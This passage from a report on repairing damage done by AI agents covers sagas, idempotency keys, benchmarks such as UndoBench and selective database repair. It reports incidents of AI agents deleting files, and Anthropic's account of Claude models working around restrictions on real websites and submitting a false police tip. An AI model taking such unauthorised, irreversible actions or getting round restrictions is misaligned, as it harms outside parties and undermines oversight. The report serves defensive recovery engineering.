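Timing also helped, because Baude came back from lunch to a message in which Claude admitted the error, as Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports. Without that message, he would soon have noticed that the current syllabus was gone. But a professor may open old lecture notes only once a year, so he might not have looked for them until after Dropbox had discarded its copies. Restore points for rarely used files therefore need to last longer than those for files people open every day.

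The third case may not involve an agent. On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relays the claims of the newspaper's unnamed sources, who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server and that nobody could recover the files. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) puts the loss at many hundreds of days of work. A spokesperson for the show confirmed a technical breakdown but didn't know of any AI involvement.

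The broadcaster, TV4, later investigated and concluded that human error caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, also said a backup had failed. Neither account comes with a published log. But TV4's finding rests on an investigation and a named executive, while the claim about an agent rests on anonymous sources, so the case shouldn't count as an established agent error.

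Regardless of who deleted the edit, the failed backup turned a mistake into a long delay. The raw footage survived, so the producers could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from November 22 into 2027. A backup program can run without errors every night and still produce files that nobody can open. Restoring one finished episode to a spare machine each month and playing it would be an easy way to check for this.

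## Repairing effects that cannot be rolled back

Restoring the shop's database would correct the kettle's cost and price, but the hotel would still have a quote for £900. A rollback changes only the systems that the company controls. Once an agent has sent an email, charged a card or placed an order with a supplier, the company needs to take a new action to repair the mistake, and some mistakes cannot be fully repaired.

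### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if a later action can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensatable if a later action can offset the effect but leaves some trace or cost, and irreversible if nothing can offset it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) sorts agents' tasks into these classes. Of the 12 workflows in its main test, nine are compensatable and two, which send messages, are irreversible. Only one, which labels a software release in a code repository, is reversible.

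Whether an effect can be reversed can depend on timing and on who holds the result. Suppose a shop's agent emails a quote to the wrong hotel. If the mail service holds outgoing messages for 30 seconds, the shop can cancel the email during that time. After that, the email is in the hotel's mailbox, and the shop generally can't delete it, even if nobody has opened it. Sending the email is then irreversible, although a quick correction may prevent any harm.

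A refund is the usual example of compensation, but it doesn't restore the earlier state. The customer's statement shows two entries, and the shop may lose the processing fee. If the charge overdrew the customer's account, the bank may have added a fee that the refund doesn't cover.

Disclosing a secret is irreversible because nobody can make the recipient forget it. The shop can't replace a customer's medical history, but it can replace a password. Replacing the password makes the disclosed copy useless but doesn't undo what someone has already done with it.

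### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a way to run a job that is too long for a single database transaction. The job consists of steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, which take effect one at a time, and each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. If every step succeeds, the job is done. If a step fails after the first j have succeeded, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse, so the full sequence is

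T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the hotel accepts a corrected quote of £1,200, and the shop's agent handles the order in four steps.

| Step | Action | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a courier | Cancel the courier | A £15 cancellation fee |
| 2 | Charge the hotel £1,200 | Refund £1,200 | Two entries on the statement, perhaps a card fee |
| 3 | Email the hotel a delivery date | Email a correction | Whatever the hotel did after the first email |
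| 4 | Reserve 40 kettles in the warehouse | Release the kettles | Nothing |

The warehouse has only 25 kettles, so step 4 fails. The software emails a correction, refunds the £1,200 and cancels the courier. The shop has lost £15 and annoyed a customer. If the agent had reserved the kettles first and sent the email last, the shortage would have cost nothing. Steps likely to fail should therefore come before steps that are hard to undo. An agent chooses its own order unless the harness enforces one.

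A saga also gives weaker protection than a database transaction, because other people can see and use the results of each step before the job ends. For example, the hotel may have thrown out its old kettles after reading the delivery date.

For agents' mistakes, the larger problem is that a saga starts compensating only when a step reports a failure. When the shop's agent entered £15 instead of £20, every step succeeded, so nothing would have triggered compensation until a person noticed. By then, the courier may no longer accept cancellations. It helps to record with each action how long it can be compensated.

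### When the compensating action fails

A compensating action is an ordinary request to a service, so it can fail too. Suppose the payment service rejects the refund because the hotel has closed its card account. The order can't go ahead without the kettles, and the software can't finish undoing it. Retrying would help if the service were briefly down, but it won't help when the account is closed. The software should still cancel the courier, since that doesn't depend on the refund, and then pass the refund to a person, who can send the £1,200 by bank transfer.

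That person needs a list of what is still outstanding. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) describes a program that labels each effect of a cancelled job. An effect is "clean" if its compensation worked, "leaked" if it was irreversible and had already gone out, and "unresolved" if its compensation failed, didn't exist or left a cost behind. The program reports leaked and unresolved effects to an operator, who would see both the missing refund and the £15 fee.

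There is little evidence on how well agents handle this situation. Sah and colleagues list compensation as one of five points at which a task can break, but they didn't test faults at that point.

The payment service may also accept the refund but fail to deliver its reply. The agent then can't tell whether the hotel has its money, and retrying may refund the hotel twice.

### Lost acknowledgements and idempotency keys

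A lost acknowledgement is a reply that goes missing after the server has carried out a request. The agent may be unable to tell this from a request that never arrived, because both can end in a timeout. Retrying is correct if the request never arrived, but harmful if the server has already carried it out.

An idempotency key lets the server recognize a repeated request. For the hotel's refund, it works as follows:

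1. The harness creates a unique key for the refund, stores it and sends it with the request.
2. The payment service makes the refund and saves the key with the result.
3. The reply gets lost, so the harness sends the request again with the same key.
4. The service finds the key in its records and returns the saved result without making a second refund.

This works only if both requests carry the same key. Some programs compute the key from the request. Sah and colleagues, for instance, used a hash, a short code calculated from the task, the tool's name and its inputs. But an agent writes each request afresh, so it may describe the same payment as "Refund for 40 kettles" the first time and "Kettle order refund" the second. The two hashes then differ, and the service makes both refunds. The harness can avoid this by creating the key from stable values that the model doesn't generate, such as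 the order number and the type of action.

Computing the key from the content can also cause the opposite error. If a customer wants two identical £25 gift cards and the agent buys them in separate calls, both calls get the same key, and the customer receives only one card. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that their keys work only if identical calls within a task always refer to the same operation.

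A restored agent can pay twice even if every reply arrives, because its restored messages don't include the first payment. An idempotency key won't prevent this if the harness gives the repeated request a new one. Wang and colleagues cite a security study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback. The remedy is to log completed outside effects somewhere the rollback doesn't change. Wang and colleagues also describe ACRFence, a program that uses such a log to give a restored agent the recorded result instead of letting it repeat an irreversible action.

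### UndoBench

Sah and colleagues measured how often agents recover from a lost acknowledgement, where a server makes a change but its reply never reaches the agent. UndoBench, which they published in October 2026, has 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases and customer records. They kept 12 of the workflows for the main test. In each trial, an agent did the same task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgement. The researchers checked the final state of the simulated services and a log of every change, because a renewed subscription can look the same whether the agent charged for it once or twice.

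The main study tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in 2,880 paired trials covering two agent frameworks and three recovery methods, with 20 repetitions. The agents completed 83.54% of the fault-free runs. When they completed the fault-free run in a pair, they recovered from the fault in the other run only 46.72% of the time. Recovery required finishing the task without missing or duplicating a change.

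The simplest recovery method, naive retry, repeats a failed call up to three times. The second method adds an idempotency key to every call that makes a change. The third keeps a local journal of the agent's calls but can't query the services to find out what happened. Sah and colleagues later ran the same test with two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

| Method | Recovered, small models | Duplicated an effect, small models | Recovered, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Recovered, GLM-5.2 |
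|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.8% | 53.3% | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| Local journal | 43.9% | 51.7% | 22.1% | 21.7% |

Naive retry duplicated an effect in 512 of its 960 trials with the small models (53%). Keys reduced this only to 436, because just three of the 12 workflows used a service that checks them. In those three, agents with keys caused no duplicates. In three more, the services prevented duplicates by themselves; for example, a database rejected a second copy of the same table. All 436 duplicates came from the other six workflows, which had no protection. In five of those six, agents with keys duplicated the change every time.

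With so few workflows, the overall advantage of keys is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0 to 24 percentage points). Repeating each workflow 20 times narrows the interval only slightly, because the outcome depends mostly on which service the agent was using.

The newer models did no better. They completed about 79% of the runs without a fault, but with naive retry they duplicated effects in 65.6% (Gemini) and 51.3% (GLM) of trials. The retry loop may be partly responsible, since it repeats a failed call and gives a better model little chance to check first. Neither model is among the strongest available, but Wang and colleagues cite another benchmark, LIMBO, that tested frontier models. Those models duplicated writes that were still in progress or arrived a second time in 56% to 74% of episodes.

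Sah and colleagues then added support for keys to all 12 services and tested the newer models again. Recovery rose to 97.24%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent had called any tool, because the model's provider returned an error or an unusable response. A company usually can't add this support to another company's service, and sending a key to a service that ignores it does nothing, so the company should find out which services honor keys before it lets an agent retry calls to them.

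If a service doesn't support keys, the agent can check whether the change was made before it retries. Sah and colleagues also tested a method that does this and stops if it can't tell. It recovered every time on the 11 workflows that the agents could normally complete. But the test favored this method because the server had always made the change, so doing nothing was always safe. After a real timeout, the refund may not have happened, and an agent that stops leaves the hotel without its money until someone checks.

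Recovery also depended on when the fault struck. When the connection failed before the server had changed anything, naive retry with the newer models recovered 78% of the time and caused no duplicates in tasks that the agents could normally complete. When the fault struck halfway through a multi-part change, naive retry, keys and the journal never recovered on any of the four workflows tested. Looking first worked on one of them, a cloud deployment. In another, an interrupted Git command had left a lock file that blocked the next command, and the method had no step for removing it.

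The researchers used simulated services and caused exactly one fault per run, so the 53.33% measures what happened after a reply went missing, not how often agents in production charge customers twice.

### Preparing the repair before acting

Some researchers have tried to work out how to undo an action before the agent takes it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that looks for a way back and blocks the action if it can't find one. A person first writes a list of the agent's tools and sorts their effects into five tiers:

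1. Another tool undoes the effect exactly.
2. Another tool undoes it if some condition holds.
3. Another tool compensates for it at a loss.
4. The action uses something up for good.
5. The action has an effect outside the system.

Each step of a possible recovery sequence gets a score from 0 to 1. Effects in the last two tiers score 0. A compensation's score is the author's confidence in that entry multiplied by the share of value it preserves. For example, if the shop is 95% confident that its refund tool works and estimates that a refund loses 10% of the value, the refund scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

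Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. It raised the airline scores of four models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1, but often lowered scores for the stronger models and on the retail tasks. With one model, gpt-oss-120B, the retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to return delivered goods 150 times, although customers often want a return.

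Even the airline gains may not come from finding recovery sequences. When the researchers kept only the first tier, which left almost every change blocked, one model gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program. Refusing nearly everything may have just stopped a weak agent from making mistakes. POLAR also relies entirely on the person's list and never runs the recovery sequence, so a wrong entry could lead it to approve an action that nobody can undo.

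Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the job fails. It delays irreversible actions instead of blocking them. For example, when the agent tries to send an email, Atomix holds it and reports the email to the agent as queued. Atomix sends the email only when all the steps have finished and no earlier job can still change the same records.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the job failed or another plan replaced it. Atomix released none of them, while a saga released 400, because a saga can compensate for an email after sending it but can't hold it back. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. In simulated retail tasks where 30% of the calls failed, agents with Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leaving damage, compared with 0% to 7% for most other methods. Replaying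 from a checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, but it released 200 of the unwanted emails in the email test.

Atomix depends on someone classifying each tool correctly and on every call passing through it. When a test deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Atomix also doesn't check whether an email is true unless the company adds its own check. If the shop's agent wrongly quotes £900 and all its steps succeed, Atomix will send the quote. If a job contains two irreversible actions, the first may take effect before the second fails.

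*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that records how to undo each change while making it. The program sits between the agent and a database. In a single transaction, it saves the rows that a command will affect, runs the command and records which rows changed. To undo the agent's work, it works through these records in reverse order, restoring the old values and deleting the rows that the agent added. It also restores the agent's local files and running processes from a snapshot, so that they match the database.

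On 50 database tasks, Planarian made the work take about 3% longer. That is a small slowdown, but Guo and colleagues did not measure how often the database was correct afterwards. The prototype handles only SQL, the language of database commands, and rejects any call that it can't undo. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent works on. In the shop, a clerk might edit the kettle's description after the agent changed its cost, and restoring the old row could erase the clerk's edit.

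For the hotel's order, POLAR would not send the confirmation email if the shop had listed email as an outside effect, so a person would have to send it. Planarian could undo the agent's stock and price changes but couldn't handle the email. Atomix would hold the email until the courier, the payment and the kettles were settled, which is what the shop needs, as long as its contents are right.

### When the damaged system belongs to someone else

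On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. This happened during Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Anthropic assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on July 18 the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms on an undisclosed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

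Anthropic couldn't roll back the tip because it was in the police department's system. Anthropic had a record of what the model sent, but only the police could find the tip, remove it and check whether anyone had acted on it. Anthropic's only compensating action was to tell them. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic did so on October 7, 81 days after the model submitted the form.

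The delay did little damage only because a filter had already caught the tip. Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the site treated the tip as spam and that it never reached detectives. If it had, they could have spent weeks on a false lead or raised it with the victim's family, and no later message from Anthropic could have undone that. A useful notice to the owner of an affected system gives the exact text, the time and the page, so the owner can find the entry without searching all the others.

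Holding back irreversible actions would have been harder here than in the shop, which knows its agent's tools in advance. An agent that browses the web uses the same click tool to search a library catalog and to submit a police tip, so a list of tools can't separate harmless actions from irreversible ones. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which also prevents harmless browsing but doesn't require anyone to classify clicks. A company whose agents need the web could instead allow form submissions only on sites whose owners have agreed to receive them.

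## Reversing only the wrong changes

Within its own systems, a company can reverse the agent's wrong changes and the later changes derived from them, and keep the rest. Selective reversal is an alternative to restoring everything or leaving the errors in place. It can undo correct work or miss errors, so a good repair has to keep both to a minimum.

### Precision and recall

A repair's precision is the share of reversed changes that were wrong. Its recall is the share of wrong changes that it reversed.

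precision = wrong changes reversed ÷ all changes reversed

recall = wrong changes reversed ÷ all wrong changes

Suppose a shop's agent makes 400 writes to a database, 60 of them wrong. In the same period, staff and other programs make 2,000 writes, of which 25 are wrong because they derive from the agent's wrong writes, such as prices computed from wrong costs. In total, 85 of the 2,400 writes are wrong. Every write is to a different record, so reversing one never affects another.

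| Repair | Changes reversed | Precision | Recall | Correct changes lost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole database | 2,400 (85 wrong) | 3.5% | 100% | 2,315 | 0 |
| Undo everything the agent wrote | 400 (60 wrong) | 15% | 71% | 340 | 25 |
| Selective repair | 90 (80 wrong) | 89% | 94% | 10 | 5 |

Undoing everything the agent wrote would discard 340 correct changes and miss all 25 derived errors, though a single query can find those writes if the agent has its own account. Some undo features cover even less. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that reverses the agent's latest file operation first, stores only 50 operations, and covers only changes made through the agent's own tools. With a 50-operation limit, the shop couldn't undo 350 of the 400 writes.

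The shop can measure precision after a repair by having someone review the 90 reversed changes. Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the errors the repair missed. Staff could check a random sample of the 2,310 writes the repair left alone, but if five errors remain, a sample of 200 would miss all of them about 64% of the time. Staff would have to check about 1,040 writes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

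Low precision can do more harm than the number of lost changes suggests. *From Outcomes to Components* (Ye and Hu, 2026) corrupted some rows in a database of about 600,000 transaction records, then showed AI models how the summary reports had changed. The models had to choose which rows to repair and how. In 17 of 108 repairs, replacing the model's change with the exact reverse of the fault made the result worse, and in all 17 the model had selected unaffected rows. The exact reverse was stronger than the model's own change, so it did more damage to those rows.

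Poor recall was also hard to make up for. In a traffic simulation, Ye and Hu examined repairs that had selected few of the affected records. Applying the model's change to the right records achieved 79.4% of the possible improvement. Keeping the records the model had selected and tuning the size of the change achieved only 43.7%.

### Undoing dependent transactions

In 2002, Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu published algorithms for repairing a database after an attacker's transactions had taken effect. An agent's mistakes leave a database in much the same condition. The basic method goes through the log twice:

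1. Starting at the first bad transaction, the software reads forward and marks every later transaction that depends on a marked one. This is the affected-set rule from earlier.
2. Starting at the end of the log, it reads backward and restores the values that the marked transactions overwrote.

The software keeps the results of unmarked transactions but cancels correct work that used a wrong value. For example, if a clerk took an order at a wrong price, the software cancels the order, and someone has to enter it again at the right price.

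The basic method also requires the database to stop accepting new transactions during the repair. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu developed other versions that let new transactions continue, but one of these may read a wrong value before the repair corrects it, which adds to the damage.

The main overhead during normal operation is recording what each transaction read. The three researchers used standard database benchmarks to show that engineers could work out much of this in advance by analyzing each type of transaction. This works for a conventional program, which runs the same few types all day, but an agent that composes its own database commands has no fixed list of types to analyze.

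### Rewind, repair, replay

Correct work that used a wrong value can survive if the software performs it again after the repair. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email service that does this. A program between the users and the mail server records each user's action as a "verb", which captures what the user wanted and not what the server did about it. For example, a verb might record that a user asked to delete a certain message, identified by a code that never changes. If an operator makes a mistake, recovery has three steps:

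1. Rewind: the operator returns the whole system to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. Repair: the operator fixes the problem in any way that works.
3. Replay: the software performs the recorded verbs again on the repaired system.

If a spam filter mistakenly threw away good mail, the replay delivers it. An ordinary backup can't recover those messages, because the server never stored them.

Brown and Patterson measured the overhead with a simulated load of 10,000 users. Recording added from 62 milliseconds for an empty mail-delivery session to 484 milliseconds for a median mail-reading session. The log would have taken about 0.45 GB per 1,000 users per day once they fixed a bug that filled it with junk. Rewinding took 590 seconds, mostly spent copying files. The storage system's built-in restore took 8 seconds, but the operator couldn't undo it afterwards.

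Replay ran at only 1.3 times the speed of the original peak traffic. At that rate, replaying the 73 hours of work since the shop's kettle error would take about 56 hours if every hour had been as busy as the peak, and less if some were quieter.

The design assumes that users reach the service through a narrow, well-defined protocol. Thirteen verbs covered the most common email functions, whereas an agent may use dozens of tools across several services. It is also unclear what to record as an agent's intent. Replaying the logged command "set the kettle's cost to £15" will enter £15 again, while replaying the instruction to process the invoice means running the model again, and the model may do something different.

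### Re-executing only what changed

Replaying everything wastes time when most of the work never touched the error. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, describe Retro, a program that repairs a Linux computer by running only the affected actions again. In normal use, Retro records which processes read and wrote which files, and it saves periodic checkpoints. An administrator then identifies the bad action, and Retro does the following:

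1. It replaces the bad action with one that does nothing and rolls back the files that the action changed.
2. It finds the next action that used those files and compares the action's repaired inputs with its original ones.
3. If nothing relevant has changed, it skips the action. Otherwise, it rolls back what the action produced and runs it again with the repaired inputs.
4. It repeats the comparison for later actions until none remain.

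The comparison prevents much unnecessary work. In one test, an attacker had changed the administrator's password. Every login reads the shared password file, but most logins depend on only one line of it. Retro had to repair one process and four files with the comparison, rather than 430 processes and 274 files without it.

Retro repaired the damage from all ten attacks in the tests, six without human help. In two others, a person had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two a person had to redo some work. Kim and colleagues compared Retro with Taser, an earlier program, on six of the ten attacks. Taser's broadest setting had poor precision, undoing legitimate work in all six, and its narrowest had poor recall, missing part of the damage in four. Retro avoided both problems, although its own developers ran the comparison.

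Recording this much detail slows the system and takes a lot of storage. A website for submitting research papers ran 35% slower and produced 4 GB of logs a day, although a spare processor core offset nearly all of the slowdown. The most demanding workloads ran 89% to 127% slower and produced 100 to 150 GB a day. Repairs could be quick. Repairing the damage from one small attack took 0.3 seconds when the log held little else, and 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times larger.

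Retro is designed for cases where all the damage is on one computer, the operating system's records are trustworthy, and the administrator finds the bad action before the logs that cover it are deleted. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) describes an early prototype that extends the approach to several machines.

### Assumptions that agents break

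| Assumption | What happens with an agent | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The software knows what each action read | The agent's context holds everything it has seen, and it may have used only some of it | Count everything it saw as read |
| The same inputs give the same result | The model may choose differently | Keep the recorded steps from before the error and rerun only the later ones |
| All actions pass through one computer or protocol | The agent works in several services | Record every tool call in the harness |
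| Someone can identify the first bad action | The origin is often uncertain | Start the repair from an earlier step |

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends handling reads by recording everything an agent observes through its tool calls and task inputs. This improves a repair's recall but lowers its precision.

Kim and colleagues ran into a mild form of the problem with repeated runs. An attacker had created an account before the administrator created one for a user named Alice. With the attacker's account gone, rerunning the command that created Alice's account would have given her a different ID number, and Retro would have had to redo everything she did afterwards, so they added a rule to keep her old number. An agent would need many such rules, because a rerun may change the wording of an email or the order of its writes even where the original run was correct.

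*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) adapts selective re-execution to agents. The program finds the point where a bad input first entered the agent's context, restores the latest checkpoint before that point and replays the rest without the input. Read-only tools either run against a saved copy of the environment or return their recorded results. Tools with real consequences run in simulation, and the program matches each call to the original so that a payment doesn't go out twice. If the agent would now pay a different amount, the original payment still needs compensation.

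All of these methods depend on records made before anyone knew of an error. Ding and colleagues note that a system has to save the link between a stored record and an action when the agent acts. In most of the systems they surveyed, someone who later found a bad record would have no definite list of decisions to repair.

### When someone has since edited the record

Every write in the 2,400-write example had its own record, but in practice people often keep editing records that an agent has corrupted. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5* (December 2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly downgrades a large sales opportunity. The company's forecast changes, and another program reassigns staff. The sales team discovers the mistake an hour later, but by then an account executive has added notes from a customer meeting to the same record. Restoring the old record could erase the notes, and correcting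 only the opportunity would leave the forecast and the staffing wrong. HYCU sells backup software, but the problem it describes doesn't depend on its product.

If an agent and a person changed different parts of a record, software can often separate the changes with a three-way merge. It compares the version from before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current one, then removes what the agent changed and keeps what people changed afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this on small text files. Restoring the whole file to its earlier version erased the later edits. The merge kept later edits that were in separate paragraphs from the agent's and left overlapping ones for a person to settle.

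*EvoUndo* (2026) ran a larger test of undoing one change to an agent's harness while keeping a later, valid one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 cases because it erased the later change. Selective methods could succeed, but they did worse when both changes affected the same structure.

A merge can't produce the correct value when both changes are to the same field and neither is right. Suppose the kettle's recorded cost was £18 before the new invoice, and the agent entered £15 when it should have entered £20. On Wednesday, the supplier announces a 10% increase, and the buyer raises the recorded cost to £16.50. The old £18 is out of date, and the current £16.50 was calculated from the agent's incorrect £15. The correct cost is £20 plus 10%, or £22, which no earlier version of the database contains.

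The right repair depends on what the buyer did and why.

| What the buyer did after the agent entered £15 | Cost in the record now | What should be true now |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the cost by 10% | £16.50 | £22, which is the same increase on the right cost |
| Typed in the cost from the supplier's new price list | £22 | £22, so the repair should leave it alone |
| Corrected a typo in the description | £15 | £20, with the corrected description |
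| Stopped selling a rival kettle because this one was cheaper | £15 | £20, and the buyer should reconsider the rival kettle |

Brown and Patterson faced decisions like the one about the rival kettle. A user might delete an email because of its contents, and a later repair might change those contents. When a replay changes something a user has already seen, their program can cancel later deletions and overwrites that might have depended on what the user saw. It then tells the user, who decides again. This creates some extra work for users, but it avoids losing data to a decision that may no longer make sense.

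Staff also need evidence of the right value. Peng and colleagues developed a method for agents' memory that changes a record only when evidence available in the current task supports the change, and only as far as that evidence applies. For the kettle, the evidence would be the invoice and the supplier's notice of the increase. These justify changing this supplier's costs, but not every cost the agent entered that day.

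A list of conflicts is a poor substitute for such evidence. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), an agent combined incompatible code from two other agents on 53 tasks. It scored 52.7% with a minimal specification and 36.2 percentage points more with a full one. Adding a report of the conflicts didn't raise the score with the minimal specification and slightly lowered it with the full one. The shop's data isn't code, but a report that two costs conflict wouldn't show the staff which one is right either.

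If nobody can establish the right value immediately, the record should show the conflict, and the shop should stop quoting prices for the kettle until the buyer settles it. *StateFuse* (2026) supports this approach for agents' memory. Given the same chance to verify facts, agents that could see a conflict did better than agents whose memory had kept one value without showing the conflict.

### When precise repair is better than full restoration

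The case for precise repair rests on five premises:

1. People or programs did correct work after the error, and it is worth keeping.
2. The company can identify nearly all the wrong changes.
3. It can reverse them without damaging correct ones.
4. The errors it misses will do less harm than losing the correct work would.
5. The repair won't take so long that the delay costs more than the repair saves.

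The premise about correct work is true of almost any business that stays open, though it may be false of a test database that only the agent used. Later edits are the main obstacle to reversing changes cleanly. Whether the other premises are true depends on the numbers.

Let v be the average cost of redoing a correct change and h the average cost of a missed error. In the 2,400-write example, ignoring delay, full restoration costs 2,315v and selective repair costs 10v + 5h, so selective repair is cheaper when h is less than 461v. If redoing a change costs £2 on average, full restoration is cheaper only when a missed error costs more than £922 on average. A wrong kettle price is unlikely to cost that much, but a wrong bank account number for a supplier easily could.

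The calculation assumes that the repair missed five errors, but in practice nobody knows the number. If it had missed 43, about half of the total, the limit would fall from £922 to about £107. The shop could therefore restore suppliers' bank details from a clean backup, since they rarely change and errors in them are expensive, and repair the costs selectively.

Stopping the agent doesn't stop the error from spreading, because the pricing job keeps reading wrong costs. If the job adds 10 wrong prices an hour and the staff take eight hours to list the affected records, the list will be 80 prices short when they finish. Pausing the pricing job first prevents this with little downside. But precise repair loses much of its advantage when nearly everything depends on the error. When Kim and colleagues tested an attack that had replaced the computer's login program, Retro had to repair 530 processes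 and 303 files, and a person had to redo the users' login sessions by hand.

**Delay can cost more than lost work.** If each of the five missed errors costs £100, the selective repair saves £4,110 compared with full restoration. But if it keeps the shop closed longer, at £500 an hour, about eight extra hours cancel out the saving. PocketOS resumed work from an old backup because car-rental customers were already arriving. A company in that position can run on the restored copy, set the damaged database aside, and transfer the correct changes later, but it then has to merge them with the new work done on the copy.

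Precise repair isn't always much cheaper than redoing everything. In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) changed facts that an agent's plan relied on, then compared updating only the dependent decisions with recomputing the whole plan. With one model, both methods produced correct plans every time, but selective updating saved only an estimated 4.0% of the total cost. With another model, selective updating was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for recomputing everything. Selective updating can fail because an agent's trace can omit options the agent never looked at, and one of those may have become the best choice. Redoing everything is probably the better default when it is as easy as recomputing a plan, but a shop can't recompute three days of customers' orders.

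### Checking the repair

Staff should save the damaged state before repairing it, so that they can undo a bad repair. Retro, for instance, takes a new snapshot before it rolls anything back.

Operators can check a repair by listing the records it should change and comparing every other record immediately before and after the repair. Any difference outside the list is either new work or damage from the repair. This is a better test than comparing the repaired database with its state before the error, because a perfect match with that state may mean that later work has disappeared. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database match its starting state, but it also erased the new row.

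Business rules can reveal a half-finished repair by detecting inconsistent values. Suppose the shop's prices should be 1.5 times cost. If a repair restores a kettle's cost to £20 but leaves its price at £22.50, the kettle breaks the rule. But rules miss errors that leave the values consistent, as an agent's mistakes often do. A cost of £15 and a price of £22.50 satisfy the rule even though both are wrong.

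To find those, the staff have to reconcile the data with outside records that the agent couldn't change, such as suppliers' statements, bank records and couriers' lists, preferably ones that nobody used to design the repair. In one of their traffic experiments, Ye and Hu gave the models road counts from half the sensors and judged the chosen repair on the other half. Similarly, if the staff corrected the kettle's cost from the invoice, they could check it against the supplier's monthly statement.

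Correcting the data doesn't ensure that the agent will behave correctly next time. The staff can use the failed trace to build a regression test, which checks that a known fault hasn't returned. They save the invoice, memory and instructions the agent had when it went wrong, give these to the corrected agent in a copy of the system, and then check the cost in the database rather than the agent's report.

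The test needs many runs. Fifty-nine clean runs in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on that input is below 5%, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The staff should also vary the invoice, because an agent that has learned only that the kettle supplier uses pounds will pass the original test and may still assume dollars for the next supplier.

### Returning the agent's permissions

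An agent that has passed 59 runs could still be wrong 4% of the time, which would mean 16 errors in another 400 entries. The shop can limit the damage by issuing a new credential and widening its permissions in stages. The limits below are only an example.

| What the agent may do | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|
| Read invoices and suggest costs | A clerk finds no currency errors in 100 suggestions |
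| Enter a cost after a clerk approves it | A week without a wrong entry |
| Enter up to 20 costs a day without approval | Daily checks against the invoices find no errors for a month |
| Enter costs without a daily limit | Suppliers' monthly statements continue to match |

At 20 entries a day, a 4% error rate would produce an average of less than one wrong cost a day, and the daily check would catch each one before many other records depended on it. If the currency error returns at any stage, the shop limits the agent to suggestions again and adds the new trace to the regression test.

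## How confident organizations say they are, and what the figures show

No public record shows how many companies could isolate and repair errors made by their AI agents. The available figures come from surveys in which executives and engineers describe their own organizations, usually for a sponsor that sells recovery or control software. The share that seems ready ranges from zero to 94%, depending on the question.

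### Veeam's survey

Veeam surveyed 600 senior executives in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific between March 16 and April 6, 2026, and published the results in *The Data & AI Trust Gap* (2026). Forty percent were very confident that they could isolate and precisely reverse an agentic AI failure. Twenty-eight percent were confident that they could detect agents operating outside approved parameters. Among organizations already running AI, 29% could identify within minutes which systems the AI had accessed, 25% what actions it had taken, 24% which decisions it had influenced and 22% which data it had used.

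Veeam calls the ability to control, monitor and recover from AI failures "critically underdeveloped" in a press release that also promotes the company's recovery software.

Veeam's report doesn't include the questionnaire or the answers below "very confident", so most of the other 60% could have been fairly confident or could have had no idea how they would do it. It is also unclear what kind of failure the executives had in mind, which matters because a wrong price in a company's own database is much easier to reverse than a quote that a customer has already accepted.

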